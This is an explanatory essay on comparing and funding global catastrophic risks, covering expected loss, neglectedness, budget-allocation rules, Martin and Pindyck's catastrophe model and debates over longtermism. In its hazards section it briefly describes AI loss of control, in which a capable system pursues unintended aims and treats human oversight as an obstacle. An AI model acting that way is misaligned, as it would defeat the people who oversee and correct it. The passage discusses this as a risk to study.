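# Ranking global catastrophic risks, and what attention to one costs the others

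## What it means to rank catastrophic risks

A global catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that seriously harms humanity worldwide, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic far deadlier than Covid-19. An existential risk is the chance of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, for example through a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Most writers treat existential risks as the most extreme global catastrophic risks. Governments, foundations and researchers have limited money and staff for reducing these risks, so they have to compare one with another.

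Definitions of a global catastrophe vary. The US Congress, in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, describes events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and reserves "existential" for human extinction. Researchers tend to set a numerical threshold. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review for the United Nations disaster office and the International Science Council, traces several. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who edited an early book on the subject, set the threshold at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage. A 2016 report for the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish charity, set it at a tenth of the world's population. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) requires both the loss of a quarter of humanity and severe disruption of systems such as food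 supply.

With about 8 billion people alive, those thresholds are 10 million, 800 million and 2 billion deaths, and the choice between them affects how much we can learn from past events. The influenza of 1918 killed at most about 100 million people, or 5.4% of the population at the time. That makes it a global catastrophe by Bostrom and Ćirković's threshold but not by the other two. Kemp and colleagues chose a quarter of humanity because they wanted to mark a loss without precedent, so nobody can estimate the frequency of such events by counting past ones.

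Existential risk is even harder to define. Bostrom's widely used definition includes the destruction of humanity's potential for "desirable future development", and people disagree about which futures are desirable. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, also asks whether the loss that matters is of potential (good futures become impossible) or of expected value (good futures become much less likely).

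### The main hazards

Researchers usually sort hazards by origin. Natural hazards would exist whatever people did. A large asteroid or comet could strike the Earth, as one about ten kilometres across did 66 million years ago. A supervolcano could throw enough material into the upper atmosphere to dim the Sun and ruin harvests. Severe space weather, in which an eruption on the Sun sends charged matter towards the Earth, could disable power grids and satellites over a wide area.

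Scientists understand some of these risks fairly well. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025), a review of the field, reports odds of about 1 in 120,000 that an asteroid wider than one kilometre will hit the Earth in the coming century. It also cites a calculation, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived, that puts the yearly chance of extinction from all natural causes together below 1 in 870,000. The calculation is less informative about the collapse of a civilisation, because early humans did not depend on electricity or on food from another continent.

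Human-made hazards are newer than natural ones and mostly harder to estimate. In a large nuclear war, smoke from burning cities could block sunlight for years and cause famine. One team of modellers estimates that a war between Russia and the United States would kill more than 5 billion people, while another expects less soot and a milder outcome. An engineered pandemic would start from a pathogen that someone had altered to spread more easily or kill more often. Kemp and colleagues define extreme climate change as warming of 3 °C or more above pre-industrial levels by 2100. AI risk is the chance that people cause a global catastrophe by misusing advanced AI systems, for example to develop weapons, or by losing control of them. Loss of control would involve a highly capable system that pursued aims its makers did not intend and treated human oversight as an obstacle. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins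 note that many leading researchers consider an extinction of this kind highly unlikely, but that many others take it seriously.

A third group consists of speculative hazards, which have no recorded instance and no accepted model for calculating their probability. One example is contact with an extraterrestrial civilisation, whether through a distant signal or an object in the solar system. It would count as natural by origin, but is placed here because of the lack of evidence. This criterion doesn't separate the groups cleanly. AI has never caused a global catastrophe either, and no accepted model gives the odds that it will, but it is classed as a human-made hazard because people are already building the technology, which gives researchers something to examine. Some speculative hazards have been assigned probabilities. Before an American particle collider began work, physicists and their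 critics considered whether its collisions might destroy the Earth, and published estimates differed by a factor of 500, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50 million.

Official and expert lists of catastrophic risks overlap but differ. The US Congress names severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and threats from emerging technologies, though Sundaram and Mani say its criteria for choosing them are unclear. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, by the American research organisation RAND, lists nearly the same six, with AI in place of emerging technologies. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* has no headings for volcanoes or pandemics but adds biodiversity collapse. None of the three includes extraterrestrial contact.

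### Expected loss, and what the next dollar buys

The standard way to compare catastrophic risks is by expected loss, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. A 1% chance that 800 million people die and a 10% chance that 80 million die both have an expected loss of 8 million deaths.

*How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with limited resources), applies the method to several groups of hazards. In its table, nuclear war ranks first for catastrophes that kill over a tenth of humanity within five years, with 41.4 million expected deaths by 2100, against 22 million for AI and half a million for natural hazards. For extinction, AI ranks first with 39.3 million, and nuclear war has 7.7 million. If the period ends in 2030 instead, nuclear war ranks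 above AI for both outcomes. The ranking therefore depends on which outcome and period the reader cares about, even if they accept all the post's probabilities.

Probability estimates can also differ because they are for different outcomes. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gives volcanoes a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. Sundaram and Mani contrast this with an estimate, by Mani and a colleague, of up to a 1 in 6 chance of an eruption that threatens civilisation. They warn that figures like Ord's make volcanoes a lower priority for funding. Much of the gap may arise because Ord counts only eruptions that would permanently end civilisation's prospects, not all those that would threaten it.

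Even if everyone agreed on every expected loss, a funder could not tell from a ranking by expected loss alone where to put the next dollar. Expected loss measures the size of a problem, but the funder needs to know how much the money would reduce it. Suppose two hazards would each kill a billion people.

| | Hazard A | Hazard B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance this century | 2% | 0.2% |
| Expected loss | 20 million deaths | 2 million deaths |
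| Chance after a further $100 million | 1.999% | 0.19% |
| Expected deaths averted | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Cost per expected death averted | $10,000 | $1,000 |

Hazard A is ten times as large a risk as hazard B, but the next dollar does ten times as much good if it is spent on B. This might be because governments have worked on A for decades and already taken the cheap measures, while nobody has yet paid for a basic warning system against B. Economists would say that spending on B has a higher marginal value, meaning the good done by the next dollar rather than the average one. B is also more neglected, because it gets little money relative to the size of the risk.

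However, the neglect of a risk does not guarantee that money spent on it will do much good. If no known measure would alter the chance of B, spending the $100 million on it would avert no deaths. Returns can also fall as spending grows. Once the warning system exists, a second $100 million might lower the chance of B only from 0.19% to 0.1895%, averting 5,000 expected deaths, and that money should then go to A. The ranking by expected loss stays the same in both cases.

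Using simple risk scores to allocate a budget can waste money. In *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets to Expensive Risk‐Reduction*, Cox (2012) simulated budgets that followed scores such as probability times impact. At worst, they achieved about 60% of the risk reduction possible with the same money. Scoring each project by risk reduction per unit of cost achieved 98 to 100%, except with the very smallest budgets. Cox assumed that risks were independent and that projects did not affect one another. These conditions favour the simple scores, and real catastrophes seldom meet them.

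The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, uses the same idea in its research plan (GCRI, 2015). The plan is to assess how likely and how severe each hazard is, then how much each possible action would reduce it and at what cost, and finally to compare those actions with what others are already doing. Formal rules for dividing a budget build on this kind of comparison.

### What a choice takes from the alternatives

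Opportunity cost is the value of the best other use of the same resource. If a funder spent the $100 million on hazard A, it would avert 10,000 expected deaths, and the opportunity cost would be the 100,000 deaths the money could have averted if spent on hazard B. The idea also applies to the skilled people, official time and public concern that work on one hazard can draw on, and different people control each of these.

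Legislatures and finance ministries decide how to spend public money, and donors and foundation boards decide how to spend private money. As GCRI observes, a philanthropist can give each dollar only once. But not all money can move freely between causes. If a space agency gave up a telescope, the money would probably go to another space project, not to a laboratory that tests AI systems. The opportunity cost of the telescope would then be the value of that other project.

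Skilled people largely choose which risk to work on, within the limits of the posts that employers and grant-makers offer. When someone chooses one risk, the loss to the others depends on how transferable that person's skills are. A specialist in radio signals who joins a search for extraterrestrial transmissions may never have been a candidate for work on pandemics, whereas a statistician or a good policy analyst could have done either.

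Ministers, agency heads and their senior staff divide their time as they see fit, apart from what the legislature demands of them. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the federal emergency agency must coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk, with a report every ten years. They must consult senior representatives of the national security adviser, the Treasury, NASA, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and a dozen other offices. Adding one more hazard to an assessment like this costs little money, but it takes hours from people who have few to spare.

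Public concern depends on what editors print, what campaigners and officials emphasise and what audiences choose to read, and nobody allocates it. Some psychologists suspect that people have a limited capacity for concern, so a new worry reduces older ones. This hypothesis is called the finite pool of worry. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite critics of the whole field who similarly think that talk of extinction may draw attention away from catastrophes that marginalised and indigenous peoples are living through now.

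People who make this sort of complaint are alleging displacement, meaning that one hazard gets less attention or money because another gets more. Displacement is easily confused with opportunity cost, which every use of a scarce resource has because the resource could have been used for something else. Displacement does not always occur. Spending on two hazards can rise together, and if spending on one falls just after the other becomes fashionable, the fall may have a different cause.

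### When reducing one risk raises another

The tradeoffs discussed so far arise from limited resources, so a larger budget would ease them. A risk-risk tradeoff arises when an action that lowers one risk raises another. According to GCRI, for example, nuclear power can reduce global warming but also increase the risk of nuclear war. More money does not remove that conflict, though it may pay for an alternative that avoids it.

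*Risk-Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection* (Baum, 2019) examines whether keeping nuclear explosives to deflect asteroids would reduce overall risk. An explosive might push an approaching asteroid off course, but a standing programme to do so could hinder disarmament or make violent use of nuclear weapons more likely. The programme is worth having only if it lowers the asteroid risk by more than it raises the risk of war. Its benefit is smaller because many deflection missions could use other methods. Its effect on war is much less clear, because scholars disagree about whether nuclear weapons make major wars more or less likely. In GCRI's summary of the paper, Baum says he expects a net increase in risk but has low confidence in that judgement.

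An action can improve the typical outcome but make the worst one worse. Kemp and colleagues describe a proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. If it worked, the typical outcome might be better than the warming it offset. But if a disaster then stopped the spraying, temperatures would jump, which could be worse than the original warming. Advanced AI may also involve a tradeoff. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?*, which compares solar storms, supervolcanoes, pandemics and AI, ranks AI as the most dangerous but suggests that it could help reduce the other risks.

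### Two disputed questions

One dispute is about which hazards belong on the list. In 2025 the Harvard astrophysicist Avi Loeb suggested that 3I/ATLAS, the third object from outside the solar system ever detected, might be alien technology. Most observers took it for a comet. *'We're not prepared!'* (Taylor, 2026) reports that Loeb asked the United Nations to set up a committee on how to respond to such objects, and got what he calls "a very lukewarm response". *America Is Finally Taking Extraterrestrials Seriously* (Kluger, 2026) describes more interest elsewhere, among politicians and scientists who want to understand UFO reports better.

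Some people would include hazards without precedent in the ranking. They argue that the lack of a past disaster is weak evidence of safety, and that a list confined to past disasters would leave out the technologies that worry many experts most. Their opponents reply that without a record or a model, any probability is close to made up, and that people can imagine such hazards endlessly. A middle option is to monitor a hazard with few resources, without ranking it beside nuclear war.

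The other dispute is whether a longer list of risks weakens work on AI risk. It might if the same officials, analysts and newspaper readers have to divide their attention among more risks. But work on an added risk may use money and skills that would never have gone to AI, or may lead governments to take unlikely disasters more seriously in general. The effect could also differ for money, people, official time and public concern.

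## How theory says to divide a budget among catastrophes

Adding a hazard to the list leaves less for the others only if money or effort moves to it. How much moves depends on how the budget-holder divides the total. Theorists have proposed several rules for this. Under most of them, the budget-holder moves money to wherever its marginal value is highest and stops when no further move would help.

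### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Hardly anyone can directly estimate how much good an extra dollar would do against a risk such as engineered pandemics. A method popular among philanthropists breaks the estimate into parts that are easier to guess. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, gives a numerical version. 80,000 Hours credits the idea to the funder Coefficient Giving and worked out the details with staff of the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford.

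Importance (80,000 Hours calls it scale) is the good that solving the whole problem would do. Tractability, or solvability, is the fraction of the problem that a doubling of effort would solve. Neglectedness depends on how much effort the problem already gets, because the less people spend on it, the larger the percentage increase that one more dollar buys. When the factors are written as ratios, most of the terms cancel:

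(good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar) = good done ÷ extra dollar

Suppose a hazard has an expected loss of 20 million deaths, the world spends $200 million on it, and doubling that spending would remove 1% of the risk. The second $200 million would avert 200,000 expected deaths, at $1,000 each. If the world spent only $20 million on a hazard with the same expected loss, and doubling that spending would also remove 1% of the risk, each death averted would cost $100.

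80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean ten times as much, so that it can add the scores instead of multiplying them. If one problem scores at least four points more than another (a factor of 100), the organization is reasonably confident that the first is the better one to work on. It regards a gap of three points or fewer as a close call. Because these margins are so wide, the method is of little use for speculative hazards. The published odds of a particle-collider disaster, for example, differed by a factor of 500, which alone would move a score by more than five points.

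Funders may also neglect a problem for a good reason. Few research institutes study the causes of ageing, partly because many scientists think the problem is very hard. How promising a problem looks also depends on how it is defined. Malaria looks better than global health as a whole because it is an unusually promising part of it, and an advocate can make almost any cause look better by choosing its boundaries carefully.

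*Against neglectedness*, a critique of the framework, points out that if nobody works on a problem, any spending is an infinite percentage increase, so tractability comes out as zero or undefined and the problem looks unsolvable. The critique adds that if the terms cancel anyway, an analyst might as well estimate the good done per dollar directly. 80,000 Hours avoids the first difficulty by assuming that every problem gets at least $1 million a year unless a thorough search shows otherwise. That is a sensible guess, but the score for a brand-new hazard then depends heavily on it. The second criticism seems right as algebra, but the factors are still useful if people can estimate them more reliably than their product, which is more likely for pandemics than for contact with aliens.

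### Dividing a budget when returns diminish

How much neglectedness matters depends on how quickly returns diminish. Cotton-Barratt, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a "law of logarithmic returns" for fields that contain many different problems. Under this law, each doubling of resources brings the same gain, whether spending goes from $1 million to $2 million or from $100 million to $200 million.

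The philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed in 1978 that first-rate discoveries arrived at a steady pace while the resources going into science grew exponentially, which is what logarithmic returns would produce. Approvals of new drugs in the United States show a similar pattern, though other causes may contribute. All this evidence comes from research and industry. Nobody can count averted catastrophes in the same way, so applying the law of logarithmic returns to them is an extrapolation.

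The law leads to a simple rule for dividing money. Let *x* be the spending on a hazard and *w* its weight, which is importance multiplied by tractability. The benefit is *w*·ln(*x*), where ln is the natural logarithm, and the next dollar adds *w*/*x*. If *w*/*x* is higher for one hazard than for another, moving a dollar to the first raises the total benefit. In the best division, therefore, *w*/*x* is the same for every hazard, and spending is proportional to weight:

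spending on a hazard = total budget × its weight ÷ the sum of all weights

If a budget of 100 units is divided in proportion to weight, three hazards with weights of 6, 3 and 1 get 60, 30 and 10 units. Adding a speculative hazard with a weight of 0.1 raises the total weight from 10 to 10.1. The new hazard gets about 1 unit, and the first hazard's share falls from 60 to 59.4.

If the budget-holder instead splits the budget equally, each hazard gets 33.3 units when there are three hazards and 25 when there are four. The added hazard gets 25 times as much as it did under the weighted rule, and the loss of benefit on the three older hazards is about 2.9 instead of 0.1.

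Under the formula *w*·ln(*x*), leaving a hazard with no money would be infinitely bad, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The rule therefore gives something to every hazard anyone can name, however implausible. Replacing the formula with *w*·ln(1 + *x*) removes the problem. The first dollar spent on a hazard then has a finite value, *w*, and the hazard gets money only if that value exceeds what the dollar would achieve elsewhere. The budget is divided so that *w*/(1 + *x*) is equal across all the hazards that get money. With the same four weights, the newcomer gets about 0.03 units. At a weight of 0.05 it gets nothing, because in this example the last dollar spent on the other three adds about 0.097.

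| Hazard | Weight | Three hazards, *w*·ln(*x*) | Four hazards, *w*·ln(*x*) | Four hazards, *w*·ln(1 + *x*) | Four hazards, equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 60 | 59.4 | 60.8 | 25 |
| Second | 3 | 30 | 29.7 | 29.9 | 25 |
| Third | 1 | 10 | 9.9 | 9.3 | 25 |
| Fourth | 0.1 | – | 1.0 | 0.03 | 25 |

The fourth hazard would get $990,000, $30,000 or $25 million of a $100 million budget, depending on the allocation rule. The rule therefore mostly determines how much a new entry diverts. An organisation that reserves a desk or an agenda item for each hazard on its list is using something close to the equal split.

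The 1 in the revised formula deserves some suspicion, because it can decide whether a small hazard gets anything. It can be read as work that people already do for other reasons but that also helps against the hazard. 80,000 Hours calls this indirect effort, and gives the example of general biomedical research, which has probably contributed more to preventing ageing than research aimed at ageing has. If the indirect effort on each hazard were worth 0.1 units instead of 1, the fourth hazard would get 0.9 units at a weight of 0.1, and 0.4 units at 0.05. The case for spending a little money is therefore stronger for a hazard on which nobody has done any relevant work than for one that existing science already partly addresses.

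Returns may also diminish more slowly than the logarithm implies, especially in a young field. Cotton-Barratt cites a study that counted first-rate contributors to scientific fields and found logarithmic growth in mature fields but square-root growth in new ones, though he doubts that such counts measure progress well. If the benefit of spending on each hazard grew with the square root of the amount spent, the best shares would be proportional to the squares of the weights, so the first hazard would get 78 units and the fourth 0.02. When returns diminish slowly, the best policy concentrates money on the largest problem.

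None of these formulas allows for fixed costs. An allocation of $30,000 would not pay for a full-time analyst for a year, so a funder would have to round it down to zero or up to the cost of the cheapest programme that works.

### Projects large enough to change the economy

So far the budget has been fixed, but a government can also choose how much to spend in total. In *Averting Catastrophes*, the economists Martin and Pindyck (2015) showed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which judges each project on its own and approves it if the benefit exceeds the cost, can fail for very large projects. It works for a dam, which hardly alters what a whole society can consume. But a project that cost a tenth of all consumption would leave people poorer, and poorer people feel each further sacrifice more. Averting one catastrophe also leaves people better off in the future, which makes the loss from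 the next one less painful.

Their simplest example has two dates, today and a later one. People would consume 1 unit at each, but two catastrophes are certain to strike at the later date unless people avert them. Each catastrophe halves consumption, so together they leave a quarter of a unit. Welfare at each date is −1 divided by consumption, and total welfare is the sum for the two dates. If people do nothing, total welfare is −1 − 4 = −5.

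If averting one catastrophe were free, later consumption would be a half and welfare would be −(1 + 2) = −3. If people instead gave up a fraction *v* of their consumption at both dates to avert it, welfare would be −3 ÷ (1 − *v*). This equals −5, the welfare if neither catastrophe is averted, when *v* is 0.40, so people would pay up to 40% of their consumption to avert either one alone. For averting both, −2 ÷ (1 − *v*) = −5 gives *v* = 0.60, so they would pay up to 60%, rather than the 80% obtained by adding the two separate amounts.

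Now suppose averting each catastrophe costs 35% of the remaining consumption. Each project passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, since 40% is more than 35%.

| Catastrophes averted | Consumption today | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

The best choice is to avert exactly one of the two catastrophes, and either will do because they are identical. Someone who would give up 40% to avert the first has 60% left, and would give up another 20 points to avert the second. Those 20 points are a third of what remains, which is less than the price of 35%.

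Martin and Pindyck then build a fuller model, in which catastrophes of several kinds arrive at random, independently of one another, and can recur. Each one permanently cuts consumption by an uncertain fraction. For each kind, let *v* be the share of consumption that people would give up for ever to eliminate it, and *t* the share that eliminating it would actually take. A number written η (eta) measures aversion to risk, and the higher it is, the more a loss hurts someone who is already poor. Economists usually put it between 2 and 5. Martin and Pindyck convert the shares into units of welfare:

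*B* = (1 − *v*)^(1 − η) − 1 and *K* = (1 − *t*)^(1 − η) − 1

With η equal to 2, a willingness to pay of 50% gives a *B* of 1, and a cost of a third gives a *K* of 0.5. In these units the benefits of averting several catastrophes add up, while the costs multiply. The best set of catastrophes to avert is the one that makes this ratio as large as possible:

(1 + the sum of the *B*s) ÷ (the product of all the (1 + *K*)s)

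Under the rule, a society that is going to avert the first of two catastrophes should also avert the second only if *B*₂ ÷ *K*₂ is greater than 1 + *B*₁. The more valuable the first project is, the harder it is for the second to qualify.

Picking projects in order of merit can therefore miss the best set. In one of their examples, the first catastrophe has a *B* of 1 and a *K* of 0.5, and two smaller ones each have a *B* of 0.6 and a *K* of 0.25. Averting only the first scores 1.33, which is more than averting either of the others alone, and averting all three scores 1.37. The best choice is to avert only the two smaller ones, which scores 1.41. A committee that started with the worst threat and worked down the list would miss this option. In general, the only safe method is to check every possible set, and with seven hazards there are 128.

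### Seven catastrophes with rough numbers

Martin and Pindyck apply the rule to seven catastrophes. The last two columns of the table give the share of consumption that people would pay to eliminate each one and whether they should eliminate it under the rule.

| Catastrophe | Chance per year | Average loss of consumption | Cost of averting | η = 2 | η = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very deadly virus | 2% | 17.5% | 2% | 15.9%, yes | 30.9%, yes |
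| Climate catastrophe | 0.4% | 20% | 4% | 4.8%, no | 18.0%, yes |
| Nuclear terrorism | 4% | 5.5% | 3% | 8.6%, yes | 14.1%, yes |
| Bioterrorism | 4% | 3% | 3% | 4.7%, yes | 7.9%, no |
| Floods | 17% | 1% | 2% | 6.1%, yes | 9.6%, yes |
| Storms | 14% | 1% | 2% | 5.1%, yes | 8.2%, no |
| Earthquakes | 3% | 1% | 1% | 1.1%, no | 2.0%, no |

The benefit exceeds the cost in every row, so an analyst who studied each hazard separately would recommend averting all seven. The rule selects five of them when η is 2 and four when η is 4. The higher value excludes bioterrorism and storms. It adds a climate catastrophe, which is rare but severe, because greater risk aversion gives severe losses more weight.

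The authors call these numbers rough, and some rest on very little evidence. Their figure for nuclear terrorism is roughly the average of two published estimates of the chance of an attack within ten years, one about 50% and the other about 5%. The cost of stopping a pandemic is a best guess. The rates for floods, storms and earthquakes describe an average country, whereas the virus would strike the whole world. The list leaves out nuclear war and asteroids, which the authors consider much less likely, and it does not include AI. The table shows that the best set can change with a single parameter that no measurement settles, so it should not be read as advice about storms.

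The model also handles the worst outcomes poorly. When η is above 1, welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, so the formulas give an answer only if near-total losses are rare enough. The possibility of extinction makes that condition hard to meet.

Many catastrophes mainly kill people rather than make survivors poorer. *Death and Destruction in the Economics of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2017) extends the model to deaths, using what people pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. With η at 2, the death of a tenth of the population is more than six times as bad as a 10% cut in everyone's consumption. The paper then compares a deadly virus with nuclear terrorism, assuming that averting each would cost 5% of consumption. Under most of its assumptions, society should avert both. With η at 4, however, society should avert only nuclear terrorism if the value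 of life is assumed to be lower, and only the virus if the population is assumed not to grow.

### What carries over to a small programme

A monitoring programme is tiny compared with the projects in that table. If one costs $10 million a year in an economy that consumes $20 trillion, or 0.00005% of consumption, and its benefit is twice its cost, then with η at 2 its *B* is about one millionth. The *B*s of the five catastrophes in the table that society should avert add up to about 0.45, so any further project has to clear a hurdle of 1.45. Adding the monitoring programme raises that hurdle to about 1.450001. Martin and Pindyck thus give no reason to think that a small programme would crowd out a large one through this effect.

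The large projects still affect the small monitoring programme, which has to clear the same hurdle of 1.45 as any other project added after them. The hurdle is this high because the model values each project as if none of the other catastrophes would be averted, which makes the future look poorer and protection more valuable than they will be. An analyst who instead values the programme with the large projects already in place can use the ordinary test of whether benefit exceeds cost.

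Small projects can matter if there are enough of them. Martin and Pindyck consider a long list of identical catastrophes. People would pay 2% of consumption to avert each one, and averting it would cost 1.5%. Society should avert 17 of them when η is 2, but only 6 when η is 4. These projects are small only by the standards of the model, since each would cost $300 billion in the $20 trillion economy, as much as 30,000 monitoring programmes.

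A programme's cost is better compared with the budget that pays for it than with the whole economy. A $10 million programme is negligible to the economy, but it equals a fifth of the yearly budget of a $50 million office. Projects within that office compete again, this time because the budget is fixed, and it is still sensible to compare whole sets of projects instead of approving them one at a time.

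The two theories seem to differ on whether to leave some hazards alone, mainly because they make different assumptions about cost. Logarithmic returns favor spreading money widely, while Martin and Pindyck's rule is to eliminate some catastrophes and ignore others. Martin and Pindyck also consider partial reductions in the chance of a catastrophe. In their benchmark case, each further reduction costs the same share of remaining consumption, so at most one hazard should be partially reduced, and each of the others should be either eliminated or ignored. If the first reductions are nearly free and complete elimination is impossibly expensive, every hazard should be reduced somewhat. Monitoring a hazard that nobody has yet examined is probably closer to this second case, although early monitoring produces information, which may not lead to a lower risk.

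### Measures that reduce several risks at once

A ranking of hazards does not show which measures would help with several of them. A food stockpile, for example, would be useful after a nuclear war, a supervolcanic eruption or a large asteroid impact. Shulman and Thornley mention advanced protective equipment for pandemics, and this equipment should work whether a pathogen came from an animal or a laboratory.

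A shared measure should be judged by adding up its benefits across all the hazards and comparing the total with its cost. In the example with weights of 6, 3 and 1, the last unit of money adds 0.1 whichever hazard it is spent on. Suppose a unit spent on a shared measure adds 0.05 against the first hazard, 0.04 against the second and 0.03 against the third. The measure is then a better use of that unit than spending it on any single hazard, because its benefits total 0.12, even though each is less than 0.1.

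Martin and Pindyck handle this by treating hazards that share a remedy, such as nuclear terrorism and bioterrorism, as a single catastrophe. On their numbers, with η at 4, the welfare benefit of averting bioterrorism alone is 2.9 times the welfare cost, below the hurdle of about 4.8 created by the other selected projects. If one programme of surveillance and intelligence could stop both kinds of terrorism for 3% of consumption, the cost they assume for averting either one, the ratio would be about 9, well above the hurdle. Assuming that one programme could stop both is generous, since inspecting shipping containers for bombs does not help produce vaccines.

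A longer list of hazards does not necessarily take money from work on AI. A new hazard can strengthen the case for measures that already protect against the old ones, in which case no other work loses funding. But if the new hazard needs instruments and specialists that are useless for anything else, paying for them can take money from other work.

### How much future generations should count

The weights in all these rules depend on whose losses count. Human extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent future generations from existing. Longtermists, who care greatly about how the distant future goes, often argue that the second loss is far larger.

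In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley (2024) say that governments should not rely on this argument, because many people reject its premise and it would require sacrifices that voters would not accept. If the future could hold 10,000 trillion people, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a billion would save 10 million expected lives. A government that counted them all equally would have to impose enormous sacrifices on its citizens for reductions in risk that nobody could detect.

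Shulman and Thornley argue that preventing the deaths of people alive today is enough to justify much more spending. They start from Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is 17%, or about 1.85% per decade at a constant risk. They assume that each would kill at least 5 billion of a world population of up to 9 billion. An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade is then about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

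By a rough calculation, cutting this risk by a tenth for 330 million people would be worth up to $3.3 trillion to a government willing to pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Martin and Pindyck's warning about judging large projects in isolation applies to sums of that size. The result also depends on Ord's figures, which are one person's judgement, and on the disputed claim that a nuclear war would starve most of the world. Shulman and Thornley reply that the estimates need not be accurate, because many measures would still be worth their cost if the risks were much lower.

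Shulman and Thornley leave longtermists a smaller role in public policy. They argue that governments should fund measures that do little for people alive today, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation, to the extent that citizens are willing to pay for them out of concern for the future. Longtermists may try to persuade citizens to pay more. Shulman and Thornley expect this policy to reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one.

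The philosopher David Thorstad attacks the longtermist calculation itself. His paper *High risk, low reward* argues that, across a range of assumptions, reducing extinction risk does less for the long-run future when humanity is in more danger, though the opposite seems natural. Suppose the chance of extinction is the same in every century. If it is 20%, a humanity that survives this century can expect about 5 more centuries, and lowering this century's risk by one percentage point gains 0.05 of a century. If the risk is 1%, survivors can expect about 100 more centuries, and the same one-point reduction gains a whole century. Removing this century's risk altogether gains one century of value in both cases, which is worthwhile but not astronomical.

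The usual reply is that we live in an unusually dangerous period and that the risk will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Surviving the next century or two would then secure an immense future. Thorstad considers this hypothesis poorly supported. In a later paper, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024), he argues that correcting three common errors in such calculations substantially lowers the estimated value of reducing existential risk, perhaps enough to threaten the case for doing it.

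*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that it would be overconfident to be nearly sure either that humanity will last a billion years or that it won't, and that even a constant risk might be far below the 0.1% a year that some economists have used. Averaging over these possibilities favours the long future. If the yearly risk is 0.1%, humanity can expect to last 1,000 years, and if it is 0.01%, 10,000 years. Someone who finds both equally credible should expect 5,500 years, much more than the roughly 1,800 years implied by the average of the two rates. The reply is a good answer to anyone who is certain that the risk will stay high, but it gives less help to longtermists who believe that themselves.

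High estimates of risk therefore have opposite effects in the two arguments. Shulman and Thornley treat a 17% chance of catastrophe as a reason to spend more, because people alive today would be the victims. In Thorstad's argument, a risk that high, if it continues, leaves less of a future to protect. A reader could accept both arguments and conclude that governments should spend heavily to protect the present generation but give the distant future little extra weight.

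The dispute also affects how money is divided between hazards, because some catastrophes are much more likely than others to end in extinction. In the earlier example, the hazards had weights of 6, 3 and 1. If only the third could wipe out humanity, and counting future generations multiplied its weight by 20, its share of the budget would rise from 10 units to 69, and the first hazard's would fall from 60 to about 21. The same multiplier would raise the weight of the speculative fourth hazard from 0.1 to 2 if it too could cause extinction, which is one reason people argue over how far to trust tiny probabilities of enormous losses. Counting future generations would take 39 units from the first hazard, while adding the fourth hazard at its original weight took 0.6.

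## When a very unlikely or poorly understood hazard is worth watching

All these rules need a probability for each hazard. If a hazard has never occurred, its probability has to come from an argument instead of a count of past cases, and the argument could be wrong. This hardly matters for ordinary risks, but if an argument puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, the chance that the argument contains a mistake is probably much larger than one in a billion.

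### Errors in the argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how to allow for such mistakes. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the safety argument is sound. A safety report estimates P(X|A), the chance of the catastrophe if its argument is sound. A decision-maker needs P(X), the chance of the catastrophe whether or not the argument is sound:

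P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is seriously flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the overall chance of catastrophe, while the possibility that the argument is sound adds only about one in a billion. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

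A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw in a paper is, if anything, too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that biomedical journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. People also make mistakes in simple arithmetic. Hospital staff make errors in roughly 1 to 2% of drug doses, even though lives depend on them.

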